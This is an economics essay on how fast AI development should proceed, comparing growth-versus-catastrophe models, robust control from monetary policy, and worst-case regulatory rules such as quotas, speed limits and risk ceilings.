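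Whether a regulator should learn from laboratory tests or from use depends on the harm. Gans argues that laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, but less well where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. AI in schools might discourage students by making their work harder to assess, or help them by giving each a personal tutor, and a laboratory would struggle to find out which. The planner in Gans's model survives bad news and uses it in the second period. A permanent loss of control over AI would leave no second period, so the case for learning by doing fails for the harm that most worries people who favour a pause. It still holds for weaker models, whose failures people can survive and study. A regulator who cannot tell which kind of learning applies might look for the rule whose worst outcome is least bad, as Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) do in *Robust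 Technology Regulation*.

### Models that weigh growth against disaster

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue for slow adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. The planner is risk-neutral and becomes more confident that the new technology is safe with every year that passes without disaster.

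In their illustration, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent, and if one is coming, the average wait is 20 years. Half the sectors cannot switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Twenty years without a disaster reduce the chance that one is coming to about 8 per cent, and 40 years reduce it to about 3 per cent. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, the best policy takes about 40 years to bring the new technology to every sector. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent, the best policy takes almost 60 years.

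In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster improvement calls for slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's power. Faster improvement also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the next few years, so a short delay sacrifices little by comparison. The result reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output. The most important assumption is that people learn how dangerous the technology is as time passes, however little they use it, though Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn. The technology also keeps improving while nobody uses it, so the model is relevant to how fast to deploy AI but offers little guidance on how fast to develop it, and pacing proposals would limit development.

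Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how large a gamble is worth taking. As Jones (2025) recalls in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, AI in that paper raises growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a one-time risk of killing everyone. Let V₁ be the total well-being society can expect with AI if it survives, and V₀ the total without AI. Society should accept a risk of δ if

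(1 − δ)V₁ > V₀

The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* puts the acceptable risk at about 30 per cent if AI brings 10 per cent growth and also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years. Without the longer lives, the acceptable risk is roughly a tenth of that, and even infinite growth barely raises it. Jones assumes that extra consumption adds less and less to well-being, up to a ceiling, so further growth soon adds little to well-being, while extra years of life remain valuable. The answer therefore depends mainly on the medical question of whether AI will extend lives.

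The acceptable risk also depends on how society values a larger population. With AI doubling population growth, the post gets acceptable risks from 8 to 52 per cent under different ways of valuing the extra people. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are more cautious than Jones. In their good outcome, a fully automated economy grows as fast as people and machines can add computing power. They find that if society cannot eliminate the extinction risk, a planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work. The gains can outweigh the risk only if extra consumption adds to well-being without limit.

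In Jones's simple model, society either accepts or refuses the gamble, and waiting does not improve the odds. In a 2025 paper, he calculates how much society should spend on improving them. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year is justified, even if future generations are given no weight. If a government is unsure how well either limits on AI's pace or safety spending will work, Brainard's result on several instruments gives it reason to use some of each.

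### How long to wait

Bostrom treats timing directly. He counts only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could cut death rates at every age to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that everyone dies at launch, launching now raises average life expectancy when

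(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent, the level at which launching now and never launching give the same average. That figure is no guide to how much risk to accept when waiting can reduce the risk, and Bostrom goes on to consider more realistic cases.

A rough calculation on Bostrom's assumptions gives a sense of how long to wait. Suppose a launch today carries a 50 per cent risk and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of a safe launch from 50 to 55 per cent, an improvement of a tenth. About one person in 40 dies in the meantime, so the delay is worthwhile. After nine years the risk is about 19 per cent, and another year would improve the chance of a safe launch by less than one part in 40, which no longer outweighs the deaths. The best delay is therefore about nine years. In his own results, delays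 are typically under ten years. They are longest when safety progress is fairly slow, because a short wait is enough when progress is very fast and waiting achieves little when it is very slow.

The assumption about whose interests count matters most. For someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, the loss from a year's delay is the chance that something else destroys civilisation that year, rather than one life in 40. If that chance is 0.1 per cent, the same calculation gives a delay of about 37 years and a risk at launch of about 1 per cent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a forum post, similarly finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors should accept more. Bostrom leaves this impersonal view for future work.

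His advice on when to pause relies on a different assumption, that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, then perhaps a year of fast progress, then a slowdown. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. This requires developers to stop at the right moment, when they have already built a dangerous system and competitors are close behind. If they cannot, the time saved by hurrying does very little for safety.

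### Risk from waiting and risk from advancing

A pause can also be dangerous for humanity as a whole. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes two sources of danger. State risk builds up with time spent at a given level of technology. The danger of nuclear war, for example, continues every year that the weapons exist. Transition risk comes from each advance, for example from an experiment that might go catastrophically wrong.

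If all risk is state risk, the total danger at each level of technology is the yearly hazard there multiplied by the years spent there. Moving twice as fast halves the exposure, while standing still at a dangerous level makes catastrophe certain eventually. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 37 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that hazards may rise and then fall as societies grow richer and pay more for safety, in which case faster growth brings the safer period forward. But in their simulation, with a hazard of 0.1 per cent today, a sudden leap of ten years' progress raises the chance of long-run survival by only 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 per cent.

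Transition risk can reverse the advice. Suppose the next stage of AI development takes T years. Existing systems carry a hazard of 2 per cent a year, and the advance itself carries a total risk of 10 per cent, however long it takes. The risks add up to roughly 12 per cent if T is 1 and 14 per cent if T is 2, so going slowly only adds exposure. Now suppose that rushing makes the advance more dangerous, so that its total risk is 10/T per cent. The sum is

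2T + 10/T

The risk is 12 per cent for one year, 9 per cent for two, 12 per cent for five and 21 per cent for ten. It is lowest at a little over two years, which is slower than full speed but well short of a halt.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach the same conclusion in general. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, quotes a passage from the December 2025 version of their paper, in which they explain that faster growth increases transition risk if hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The risk-minimising growth rate may then be finite, though it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. The commentary nevertheless concludes that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." That does not follow from the passage. A permanent halt is unsafe if the present is dangerous, but a slower pace or a temporary pause could still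 be safer than the current pace.

The argument for speed also assumes that everything affecting risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which only the dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and the chance of long-run survival can fall to zero. AI pacing proposals aim to slow capabilities while safety research continues, so a result about technology as a whole does not count directly against them.

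The case against a particular pause rests on the state risk that accrues while it lasts. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total risk if AI's share of the danger is large compared with all other sources, and to raise it otherwise. The risk from models already in use counts as part of the risk of waiting, because a pause leaves them running. If the hazard during a pause is 0.1 per cent a year, waiting ten years lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point, which even modest progress in safety research would offset. If the hazard is 1 per cent a month, waiting a single month lowers it by the same amount.

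## Robust control: policies for a model that may be wrong

Brainard's policymaker does not know how strongly policy works but can assign a probability to each possibility. In the 1990s several economists asked what a central bank should do when it cannot assign those probabilities. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent borrowed an answer from engineers, who build control systems for machines that their equations describe only roughly. The policymaker keeps one model as a baseline, accepts that it is an approximation, and looks for a policy that still works tolerably well if the true model is close to the baseline.

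### A game against an imagined opponent

Hansen and Sargent turn this search into a game. The bank picks a policy to keep its loss small, and an opponent, usually called "nature", distorts the model to make the loss large. In the version QuantEcon presents, nature adds a hidden term to each period's random shock and incurs a penalty that grows with the square of that term. The opponent is an imaginary device for finding the errors that would hurt a given policy most.

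The idea is easiest to see in a single period. The baseline model gives outcome i the probability pᵢ, and the opponent replaces it with qᵢ. Relative entropy measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

R = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Relative entropy is the average of the logarithm of qᵢ/pᵢ, taken with the distorted probabilities. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. It becomes infinite if the opponent gives any weight to an outcome that the baseline rules out, so the opponent can make bad outcomes more likely but cannot add a disaster that the bank's staff left out.

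If outcome i brings a loss of Lᵢ, the opponent chooses the q's to maximise

Σ qᵢLᵢ − θR

where θ is the price of distortion. The q's must add up to one, so the first-order condition for each is

Lᵢ − θ(log(qᵢ/pᵢ) + 1) − μ = 0

where μ is a constant that enforces the adding-up. Rearranging gives the worst-case probabilities:

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(Lᵢ/θ) / Σ pⱼ exp(Lⱼ/θ)

Each outcome's weight rises exponentially with its loss. The penalty θ is in the same units as the loss, and an extra loss of θ multiplies an outcome's weight by about 2.7. When θ is very large, the penalty keeps the opponent close to the baseline. When θ is close to zero, nearly all the weight goes to the worst outcome.

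Substituting these probabilities into the opponent's objective gives θ log Σ pⱼ exp(Lⱼ/θ), and the bank chooses its policy to minimize this. The same formula describes a bank that trusts its model completely but is unusually averse to large losses. QuantEcon shows that the two banks follow identical decision rules, so an observer who sees only their decisions cannot tell doubt from risk aversion.

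### A mild inflation example

Suppose staff think that inflation next year will be 2, 3 or 4 per cent if the bank does nothing, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. The target is 2 per cent and the loss is the square of the distance from the target, so the losses are 0, 1 and 4. With θ at 2, the opponent multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 1.65 and 7.39. After rescaling, the probabilities are 20, 20 and 60 per cent, so the chance of the worst outcome has tripled.

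Suppose the bank can now lower inflation by exactly as much as it chooses, without harming the economy in other ways. A bank that trusts the baseline lowers it by 0.7 points, the average overshoot. A bank with θ at 2 lowers it by 0.8 points, so inflation will be 1.2, 2.2 or 3.2 per cent. The opponent's best reply then assigns a probability of 29 per cent to the highest outcome, instead of 60, because the policy leaves less damage to exploit.

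| Penalty θ | Points of inflation removed | Worst-case probabilities of the low, middle and high outcomes (per cent) | Detection error probability after 20 years (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distortion | 0.70 | 50, 30, 20 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 49, 26, 25 | 38 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 49, 22, 29 | 29 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 50, 15, 35 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 52, 6, 42 | 5 |

As θ approaches zero, the bank removes a full point, which puts the two extreme outcomes equally far from the target. Moving from 0.70 to 0.86 raises the expected loss under the baseline only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.63, but cuts the loss in the worst outcome from 1.69 to 1.31.

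The robust bank does more in this example only because the long tail is on the high side. With a long tail of low inflation, it would do less. If the outcomes were symmetric around their average, the opponent would fatten both tails equally and the bank would not change its policy.

### How much doubt is reasonable

A bank that could pick θ freely could justify removing anything from 0.7 to 1 point. Hansen and Sargent limit the choice by asking which distortions a statistician could have detected in the data. Suppose the statistician has 20 yearly inflation readings, knows that either the baseline or the distorted model produced them, and picks the model that makes them more likely. The detection error probability is the chance of picking the wrong model, averaged over the two cases. It is 50 per cent when the models are identical, since the statistician can only guess, and falls towards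 zero as the models become more different.

The last column of the table gives this probability for each θ, assuming the yearly readings are independent. With θ at 1 the statistician is wrong 16 per cent of the time, so a bank with 20 years of data has no good reason to dismiss the distorted model. With θ at 0.5 the error rate is 5 per cent, and the bank is guarding against a distortion it would probably have noticed. Researchers commonly keep the probability at or above 10 or 20 per cent, which here would mean a θ near 1. With more years of data, the same standard would require a higher θ and a policy closer to the baseline's.

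Barlevy (2010), in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*, describes this as a way to make the choice less arbitrary by leaving out models that historical data easily reject. However, it helps with only some doubts, because past data cannot be used to reject a change in the economy that has not happened yet.

### Why the early robust rules were aggressive

Giannoni (2002), in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, found that worst-case reasoning about interest rates led to the opposite of Brainard's advice, which many economists had expected it to confirm. His opponent faces no entropy penalty but must keep two numbers in a small model of the US economy within their 95 per cent confidence intervals. These are how strongly spending responds to interest rates and how strongly inflation responds to the output gap. The bank follows a Taylor rule and aims to limit swings in inflation, output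 and the interest rate itself.

With the response to the output gap fixed at 0.5, a bank that knows both numbers should raise its rate by 2.2 points for each point of inflation, while the robust bank should raise it by 8.3. Strong links in the economy make policy more powerful but also make outside shocks more damaging. In Giannoni's model the damage matters more, so the opponent picks the strongest links in the range and the bank responds more strongly to every shock. If the baseline is right, the standard deviation of the interest rate still rises by only about a fifth, because people in the model expect the strong response and inflation therefore barely moves.

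| Rule | Loss if the baseline is right | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the baseline | 2.28 | 3.30 |
| Robust | 2.46 | 3.02 |

On a rough calculation from these losses, a policymaker who considered only the two cases in the table would have to give the worst one a probability of about 40 per cent before preferring the robust rule. That is high for a case in which both numbers are at the edge of their confidence intervals, though a compromise between the two rules would be worth adopting at a much lower probability.

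*Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model* (Onatski and Stock, 2002) uses a model in which people base their expectations on the past, and varies the kind of error the bank fears. The next table shows how many points the bank should raise its rate for each point of inflation and each point of output gap. John Taylor's original 1993 rule used 1.5 and 0.5.

| What the bank guards against | Response to inflation | Response to the output gap |
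|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it trusts the model | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Any mix of bad shocks and model errors, with squared losses | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| The same mix, judged by the largest single miss | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| Errors in any part of the model, which may change over time | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Changing errors only in how interest rates affect output and output affects inflation | 3.0 | 1.73 |

Robust rules are most aggressive when the bank specifies least about how its model might be wrong. Onatski and Stock explain that the worst case is then an economy that is unstable by itself and hardly responds to interest rates, where only a forceful rule helps. As they put more structure on the errors, the robust rules become milder. When the errors are permanent instead of changing, the response to inflation falls below the 2.71 of the bank that trusts its model. They prefer the fourth row of the table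 because a two-equation model simplifies a complicated and possibly changing economy. The rule in that row is only somewhat stronger than the ordinary one.

They also tested noisy data, which is usually a reason to respond less. Moderate errors in measuring inflation and the output gap lowered the response only from 6.42 to about 6, because noise hardly changes which disasters are worst. This version of the method would therefore do little to restrain a bank that mismeasures the output gap as badly as the Federal Reserve has. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen found that guarding against errors in the model's dynamics gave a less aggressive rule, close to the one the Federal Reserve appeared to follow.

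### When robust control and Brainard agree

Barlevy applied worst-case reasoning to Brainard's own problem. The bank faces a gap of x, each unit of policy closes somewhere between b₁ and b₂ of it, and the bank will not attach odds to the values in between. The loss is largest at one end of the range or the other, so the best policy makes the losses at the two ends equal:

P = x / [(b₁ + b₂)/2]

Suppose the gap is 2 and the bank's best guess of the effect is 1. If the range runs from 0.5 to 1.5, the bank uses 2 units and aims to close the whole gap, as it would under certainty. If the range runs from 0.5 to 2.5, it uses only 1.33 units, because an overly strong effect is now the greater danger. When the range is skewed towards strong effects, the robust control formula therefore gives a smaller move than under certainty, as Brainard's does. When the range is skewed towards weak effects, it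 gives a larger move than under certainty, and Brainard's does not.

The two also agree when the bank is unsure of the sign of the effect, though robust control goes further. If policy might push the wrong way, the robust choice is to do nothing at all, whereas Brainard's formula always gives some response. The switch is abrupt, since the bank should use about 1.99 units if the effect ranges from 0.01 to 2 but none if it ranges from −0.01 to 2. The worst-case loss is close to 4 either way, so the method changes the policy completely for a trivial gain in one scenario. Barlevy concedes that some readers will find this unappealing.

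He also shows that the aggressive results come mostly from the models. If the bank doubts how persistent a shock is, a worst-case policymaker responds more strongly, but Söderström found that one who attaches symmetric odds to the possible values does too. Both respond this way because persistent shocks do more damage than brief ones. Whether a bank should respond more or less strongly depends on which error would do the most harm, and worst-case reasoning rarely changes the direction.

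### Simple rules that work in several models

A policy can be robust to small errors in one model and still fail badly in another. Levin and Williams (2003) tested this in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, using three models of the US economy. In one, households and firms look only ahead, and shocks fade quickly unless more shocks follow. In another, which Onatski and Stock had used, people look only at the past, and inflation is slow to change. The third is in between, because people look ahead but their spending and prices adjust slowly.

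In the forward-looking model the best rules are "super-inertial": each rise in the interest rate commits the bank to further rises. This works because people foresee the later rises and cut their spending at once. Giannoni, in *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty*, found that uncertainty about parameters and shocks may call for even more inertia. When Levin and Williams tested such rules in the other two models, the rules performed very poorly in the intermediate one and made the backward-looking one unstable, because people there respond to a rate rise only after it has happened, while the rule keeps adding to it. Giannoni's confidence intervals describe errors in estimating one model, and the differences between models were far larger.

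Levin and Williams then looked for a single rule that would do tolerably well in all three models. They considered rules that set the rate from current inflation, the output gap and the previous rate, and judged them by their average loss across the models and by their largest loss. Rules with moderate inertia came close to the best possible result in every model, provided that the bank cared about both output and inflation. If the bank cared only about inflation, no simple rule worked in all three.

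They explain this by "fault tolerance", meaning how slowly the loss rises as policy departs from what is best for a given model. The forward-looking model tolerates large departures, and the backward-looking one tolerates much smaller ones. A compromise policy therefore has to be close to the best policy for the least tolerant model. The same reasoning applies to a committee whose members believe in different models. A rule that is perfect for one member may look disastrous to another, but everyone may be able to accept a rule that is nobody's first choice.

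Complicated rules do worse in tests of this kind. *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1998) compared four models and found that a simple rule tuned to one of them did nearly as well as possible in the other three. Rules with more parameters fitted their own model closely but typically performed poorly in the others. Sargent objected that the four models were too alike for this to be very reassuring, so Levin and Williams chose three that differ on basic questions. In a 2010 survey, Taylor and Williams concluded that simple rules are often more robust than rules designed to be optimal. *Historical Performance of Rule Like Monetary Policy* (2023) also found no substantial gain from the added complexity of responding to forecasts rather than actual outcomes.

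### Several models, all of them wrong

Levin and Williams test a rule in each of three models, treating each model as exactly right. Hansen and Sargent's original method starts from a single model and distorts it. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2025), by Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci, combines the two approaches. Its decision maker takes several models seriously but believes that none is exactly true. The opponent may choose any probabilities but incurs a penalty of θ times their relative entropy to the nearest of those models.

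For each model on its list, the bank calculates θ log Σ pⱼ exp(Lⱼ/θ), the loss after allowing for distortions around that model. It then judges the policy by the highest of these losses. In 2021, for example, a central bank could have listed both the supply-chain and the excess-spending explanations of inflation and allowed for errors in each.

The paper also supplies axioms, or consistency requirements on choices, that lead to this rule. Researchers had wanted such a foundation for robust control for two decades. Hansen and Sargent argue that the earlier axioms describe ambiguity about how to weight the models, although robust control was originally meant to handle misspecification. The new criterion separates the two, but the bank still has to write the list and choose θ.

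### Sims's objection and the replies

Christopher Sims criticised the whole robust control programme early on in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), arguing that worst-case reasoning breaks the sure-thing principle. The principle says that someone who prefers one action to another whichever way an event turns out should also prefer it before knowing the outcome. People who break it can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, which economists call a Dutch book.

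Suppose a policymaker thinks the chance of rain is anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. He holds a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and another that pays 1 if it does not, so he is sure to receive 1. Each ticket is worth 0.30 in its own worst case. If he is offered 0.35 for each ticket and judges the offers separately, he will sell both and end up with 0.70.

Barlevy replies that consistency of this kind is a matter of taste. Many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, even after someone shows them that no single set of beliefs can justify their choices. He adds that ordinary expected-utility preferences are also open to some kinds of Dutch book. Lars Svensson objected instead that the policy may depend on a worst case that is extremely unlikely. Barlevy answers that a policymaker who cannot attach odds to the models has no basis for calling any of them unlikely.

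That answer works only if the policymaker has no idea of the odds. Central bankers usually have some idea. In Giannoni's example, few of them would put 40 per cent on the extreme corner of his range. Sims suggests a better use for the method, which is to work out what beliefs would justify the robust policy and ask whether they are reasonable. In the three-outcome example, a bank that removes 0.86 points acts as if it believed the high outcome had a 35 per cent chance, while its staff put the chance at 20 per cent. Officials can debate the 35 per cent figure much more easily than the right value of θ.

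This check is not always possible. Barlevy describes a hiker who is one mile from a long straight road and has forgotten which way it lies. Walking a mile in any direction and then following the circle one mile from the starting point guarantees reaching the road within 7.28 miles. The best possible path guarantees it within 6.40, but no set of beliefs about the road's direction would make that path the shortest on average. The hiker has a complete list of scenarios because the road must touch that circle somewhere, whereas a central bank has to draw up its own list, which may be incomplete.

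Sims's other objection has held up better. He argued that the robust-control papers carefully examined small uncertainties, such as the exact values of a model's coefficients, but assumed away large ones, such as the possibility that interest rates might fall to zero and leave the bank unable to stop a fall in prices. None of the three applied papers he discussed allowed for this possibility. In December 2008 the Federal Reserve cut its rate nearly to zero and kept it there for seven years. A bank that had followed the robust rules of 2001 would have protected itself against errors in its coefficients but entered the crisis with no plan for interest rates at zero. The entropy penalty cannot fix this, because it only changes the weights on outcomes that the baseline model already includes.

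### What central banks have used

No central bank publicly claims to set interest rates using robust control. Onatski and Stock noted in 2002 that policymakers seldom used formal decision theory, and attributed this to the difficulty of getting detailed probabilities from them. Worst-case methods avoid that difficulty, but officials must instead choose a baseline model and a penalty, which are harder to explain to a legislature than probabilities.

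These ideas reached policymakers. Much of the research came from Federal Reserve staff, and Williams became president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2018. Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in 2007 that concern about worst cases "may likewise lead to amplification rather than attenuation". Barlevy considers this reading of the early papers too general. Martin Ellison and Sargent argue that concern for robustness helps explain why the Federal Open Market Committee seems to disregard its staff's forecasts. Cieslak and colleagues found a pattern in the committee's transcripts that loosely fits this explanation, but fear of inflation alone would also produce it.

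Simple rules have had more practical influence. Federal Reserve staff routinely show the committee the interest rates that several of these rules prescribe, and in 2017 the bank began including such prescriptions in its reports to Congress. The committee uses the rules as a cross-check and has never bound itself to one. In 2021 the standard Taylor rule prescribed higher rates many months before the committee raised them.

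## Worst-case rules for the speed of AI development

Robust control gives central banks moderate answers because an inflation miss does limited damage and decades of data show how inflation behaves. A regulator who fears an AI catastrophe has neither advantage. Suppose the regulator thinks a new generation of AI models has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 100, and otherwise causes no loss. In the robust control formula, an imagined opponent distorts the regulator's model by multiplying the odds of disaster by exp(100/θ), where θ sets the penalty for distortion.

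| Penalty θ | Worst-case probability of the disaster (per cent) |
|---|---|
| No distortion | 1 |
| 50 | 7 |
| 20 | 60 |
| 10 | Over 99 |

These figures illustrate the formula and do not estimate AI risk. A regulator with θ at 50 might ask for somewhat better safeguards, while one with θ at 10 would treat disaster as almost certain and stop development. The loss of 100 is also arbitrary, because there is no agreed unit for a permanent loss of human control. Doubling the loss has the same effect as halving θ. With θ at 50, it would raise the worst-case probability from 7 to 36 per cent.

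A central bank can rule out some values of θ by calculating the detection error probability from past data. No record of AI catastrophes exists, so for AI that probability stays at 50 per cent for every θ, and the test rules out nothing. Years without a disaster give people evidence about the models in use then, but much less about stronger ones.

The formula also needs a full list of outcomes. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that nobody can write such a list for advanced AI. A drug regulator knows what liver damage looks like and mainly has to measure how often a new drug causes it, whereas many potential harms from AI have never happened and nobody has thought of them. Carpenter and colleagues propose that teams of writers invent detailed disasters and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. US insurers already do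 something similar for terrorism, and one official exercise asked them to price a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Repeating the process would lengthen the list, but the probabilities would still rest on judgement, so there would be little more data behind θ.

The economists who have applied worst-case reasoning to AI use it more narrowly. The regulator in their models guards against not knowing one or two things, such as what a company knows or how well safety research works, and takes the rest of the model as given.

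### When the company knows more than the regulator

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, the MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo study a company that raises the level of a technology, which nobody can later lower. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the company and the regulator start with the same probabilities. As it develops the technology, the company privately learns which is more likely. The regulator sees none of this and does not even know how much there is to learn. If both held the same beliefs, the company would want to go at least as far as the regulator, perhaps because other people bear part of the harm. The regulator announces in advance what the company must pay at each level, and the economists then assume the company learns in whatever way is worst for the regulator.

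Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a one-off fee combined with a hard quota gives the best guarantee. After paying the fee, the company can develop up to the quota at no extra charge, but no further. In an example with invented numbers, each unit of development is worth 1 to the company and 1 to society if the technology is beneficial. If it is harmful, each loses 1 per unit, and society also loses the square of the development level. Both sides put the chance of benefit at 80 per cent, so at level l the company expects 0.6l and society expects 0.6l − 0.2l². Their combined expected gain is highest at a level of 3, which is the quota. The fee is 1.8, the company's entire expected gain at that level.

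The regulator's guarantee is also 1.8, and no other rule can guarantee more, because the company might learn nothing and would never pay more than it expects to gain. Learning cannot reduce the result below the guarantee. If bad news makes the company stop early, society must also prefer stopping to reaching the quota, because the company is more willing to continue than society is. If the news is good, the quota prevents some gains, but averaged over all the news the company might receive, society does no worse than it would with no news.

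The quota of 3 is twice the level society would choose, because the regulator values the fee revenue. Money is poor compensation for a catastrophe, and Koh and Sanguanmoo let the regulator give revenue less weight. If the regulator gives revenue no weight, the quota in the example falls to 1.5.

They also work out what happens without a quota. The worst case is a harm that appears suddenly or not at all, so each stretch without a disaster makes the company slightly more confident, just enough to keep going when society, with the same information, would stop. In some of their examples, the regulator's loss is then unlimited. A constant tax per unit does not fix this, but a tax that rises steeply enough does. A hard quota is the extreme form of such a tax.

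If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the quota based on its own evidence, not on the company's assurance that its technology has turned out to be safe. A company would give that assurance whether its grounds for optimism were weak or strong. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare the rule to a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms may experiment freely inside a boundary. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set up some form of sandbox for financial technology, and the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

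### A speed limit the regulator will want to keep

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, limit how far a company may go in each period, rather than in total as the quota does. In their model, people learn about the technology both by developing it and by letting time pass. The regulator works out the path it would follow if it ran the technology itself, using only what it expects to know at each date, and makes that path the cap. The cap rises faster after good news and may stay where it is after bad news. The regulator charges no fee and does not count revenue as a benefit.

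Take two periods. In each, a technology at level l yields l if it is beneficial and costs l² if it is harmful. The chance that it is beneficial is 80 per cent, the highest possible level is 4, and everyone will learn the truth before the second period. If the technology proves beneficial, society will then raise it to 4. If it proves harmful, society is stuck with the first period's level and suffers the damage again. The part of the expected total that depends on l is therefore

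0.8l − 0.2l² − 0.2l²

which is highest at a level of 1. With no news on the way, the best level would be 2 in both periods. The prospect of learning halves the first cap, which is the effect of option value.

Suppose the company bears only half of the damage. Without a cap, it would choose a speed of 2. If a private test raises its estimate of the chance of harm from 20 to 60 per cent, it will choose a third. Society would prefer a sixth at that estimate, but a third is much better for society than the cap of 1. If the test is reassuring, the company will go up to the cap. The cap therefore limits the company's speed while leaving it free to slow down in response to bad news that only it has.

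Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst case than the speed limit, whatever the company may learn and however little it cares about society's losses. They also prove that if the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that is also time-consistent, meaning the regulator will not later want to replace it. Other rules can match the guarantee, for example by adding payments that reward the company for developing right up to the cap. But once development is under way, the regulator would do better to cancel those payments, because they discourage the company from stopping when it sees danger. A company that foresaw the cancellation would not respond to the payments.

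The guarantee covers uncertainty about what the company knows and wants, but not about how dangerous the technology is. The regulator must still decide how likely the technology is to be harmful and foresee how its own evidence will arrive. In the two-period example, a regulator who puts the chance of harm at 50 per cent sets the first cap at 0.25, while one who puts it at 5 per cent allows the maximum of 4 straight away. Worst-case reasoning doesn't settle that disagreement, which is the main one in AI policy. The model also assumes a single company, no foreign rival, and a regulator who can observe the level of the technology and enforce the cap.

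Koh and Sanguanmoo say they do not know where the limits should be or who should set them. They consider a 2023 open letter calling for a pause premature in hindsight, because AI had not caused significant harm by mid-2026 and continued scaling had taught people a lot. They also say that slower development can give people time to make a technology safer, and that the speed limit keeps both properties if harmful technologies can become safe over time. The level of the limit would then depend on how fast they become safe.

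### Promising a risk ceiling and a deadline together

Gan considers two promises a regulator could make without knowing how productive safety research is. The first is that the hazard will never exceed a monthly ceiling, and the second is that no stage of AI development will arrive more than 12 months late. The ceiling is a version of the risk cap proposed by the AI Futures Project, and the 12-month limit reflects the group's guess about how soon a rival could catch up.

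His model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The leading company's compute doubles every six months, and the company gives half of it to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and the rest to customers. Better models make research faster, so the company covers the second half of the distance in the last three months. The hazard at each moment is

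(state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

State hazard comes from models already in use, and step hazard comes from each advance. They correspond to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's state risk and transition risk. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard of every later model.

Gan takes his inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent at full speed and about 40 per cent if assessors cap each company's risk. It also supplied the 18 months, the year of permissible delay and the assumption of three frontier companies. Gan treats the lower figure as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and infers that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard, which he calls the fitted productivity. His results are only as reliable as the group's judgements.

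No rule can keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value. Gan's ceiling is a hazard of about 4.9 per cent a month for the three companies together, close to the group's example of 1 per cent each. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so S must reach at least log 57, or 4.05. If the company put all its compute into safety research, S would grow by 0.236 a month at the fitted productivity, only 2.7 times the usual rate because safety research has diminishing returns. Reaching 4.05 would then take 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of permitted delay, so the lower limit on productivity is 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value.

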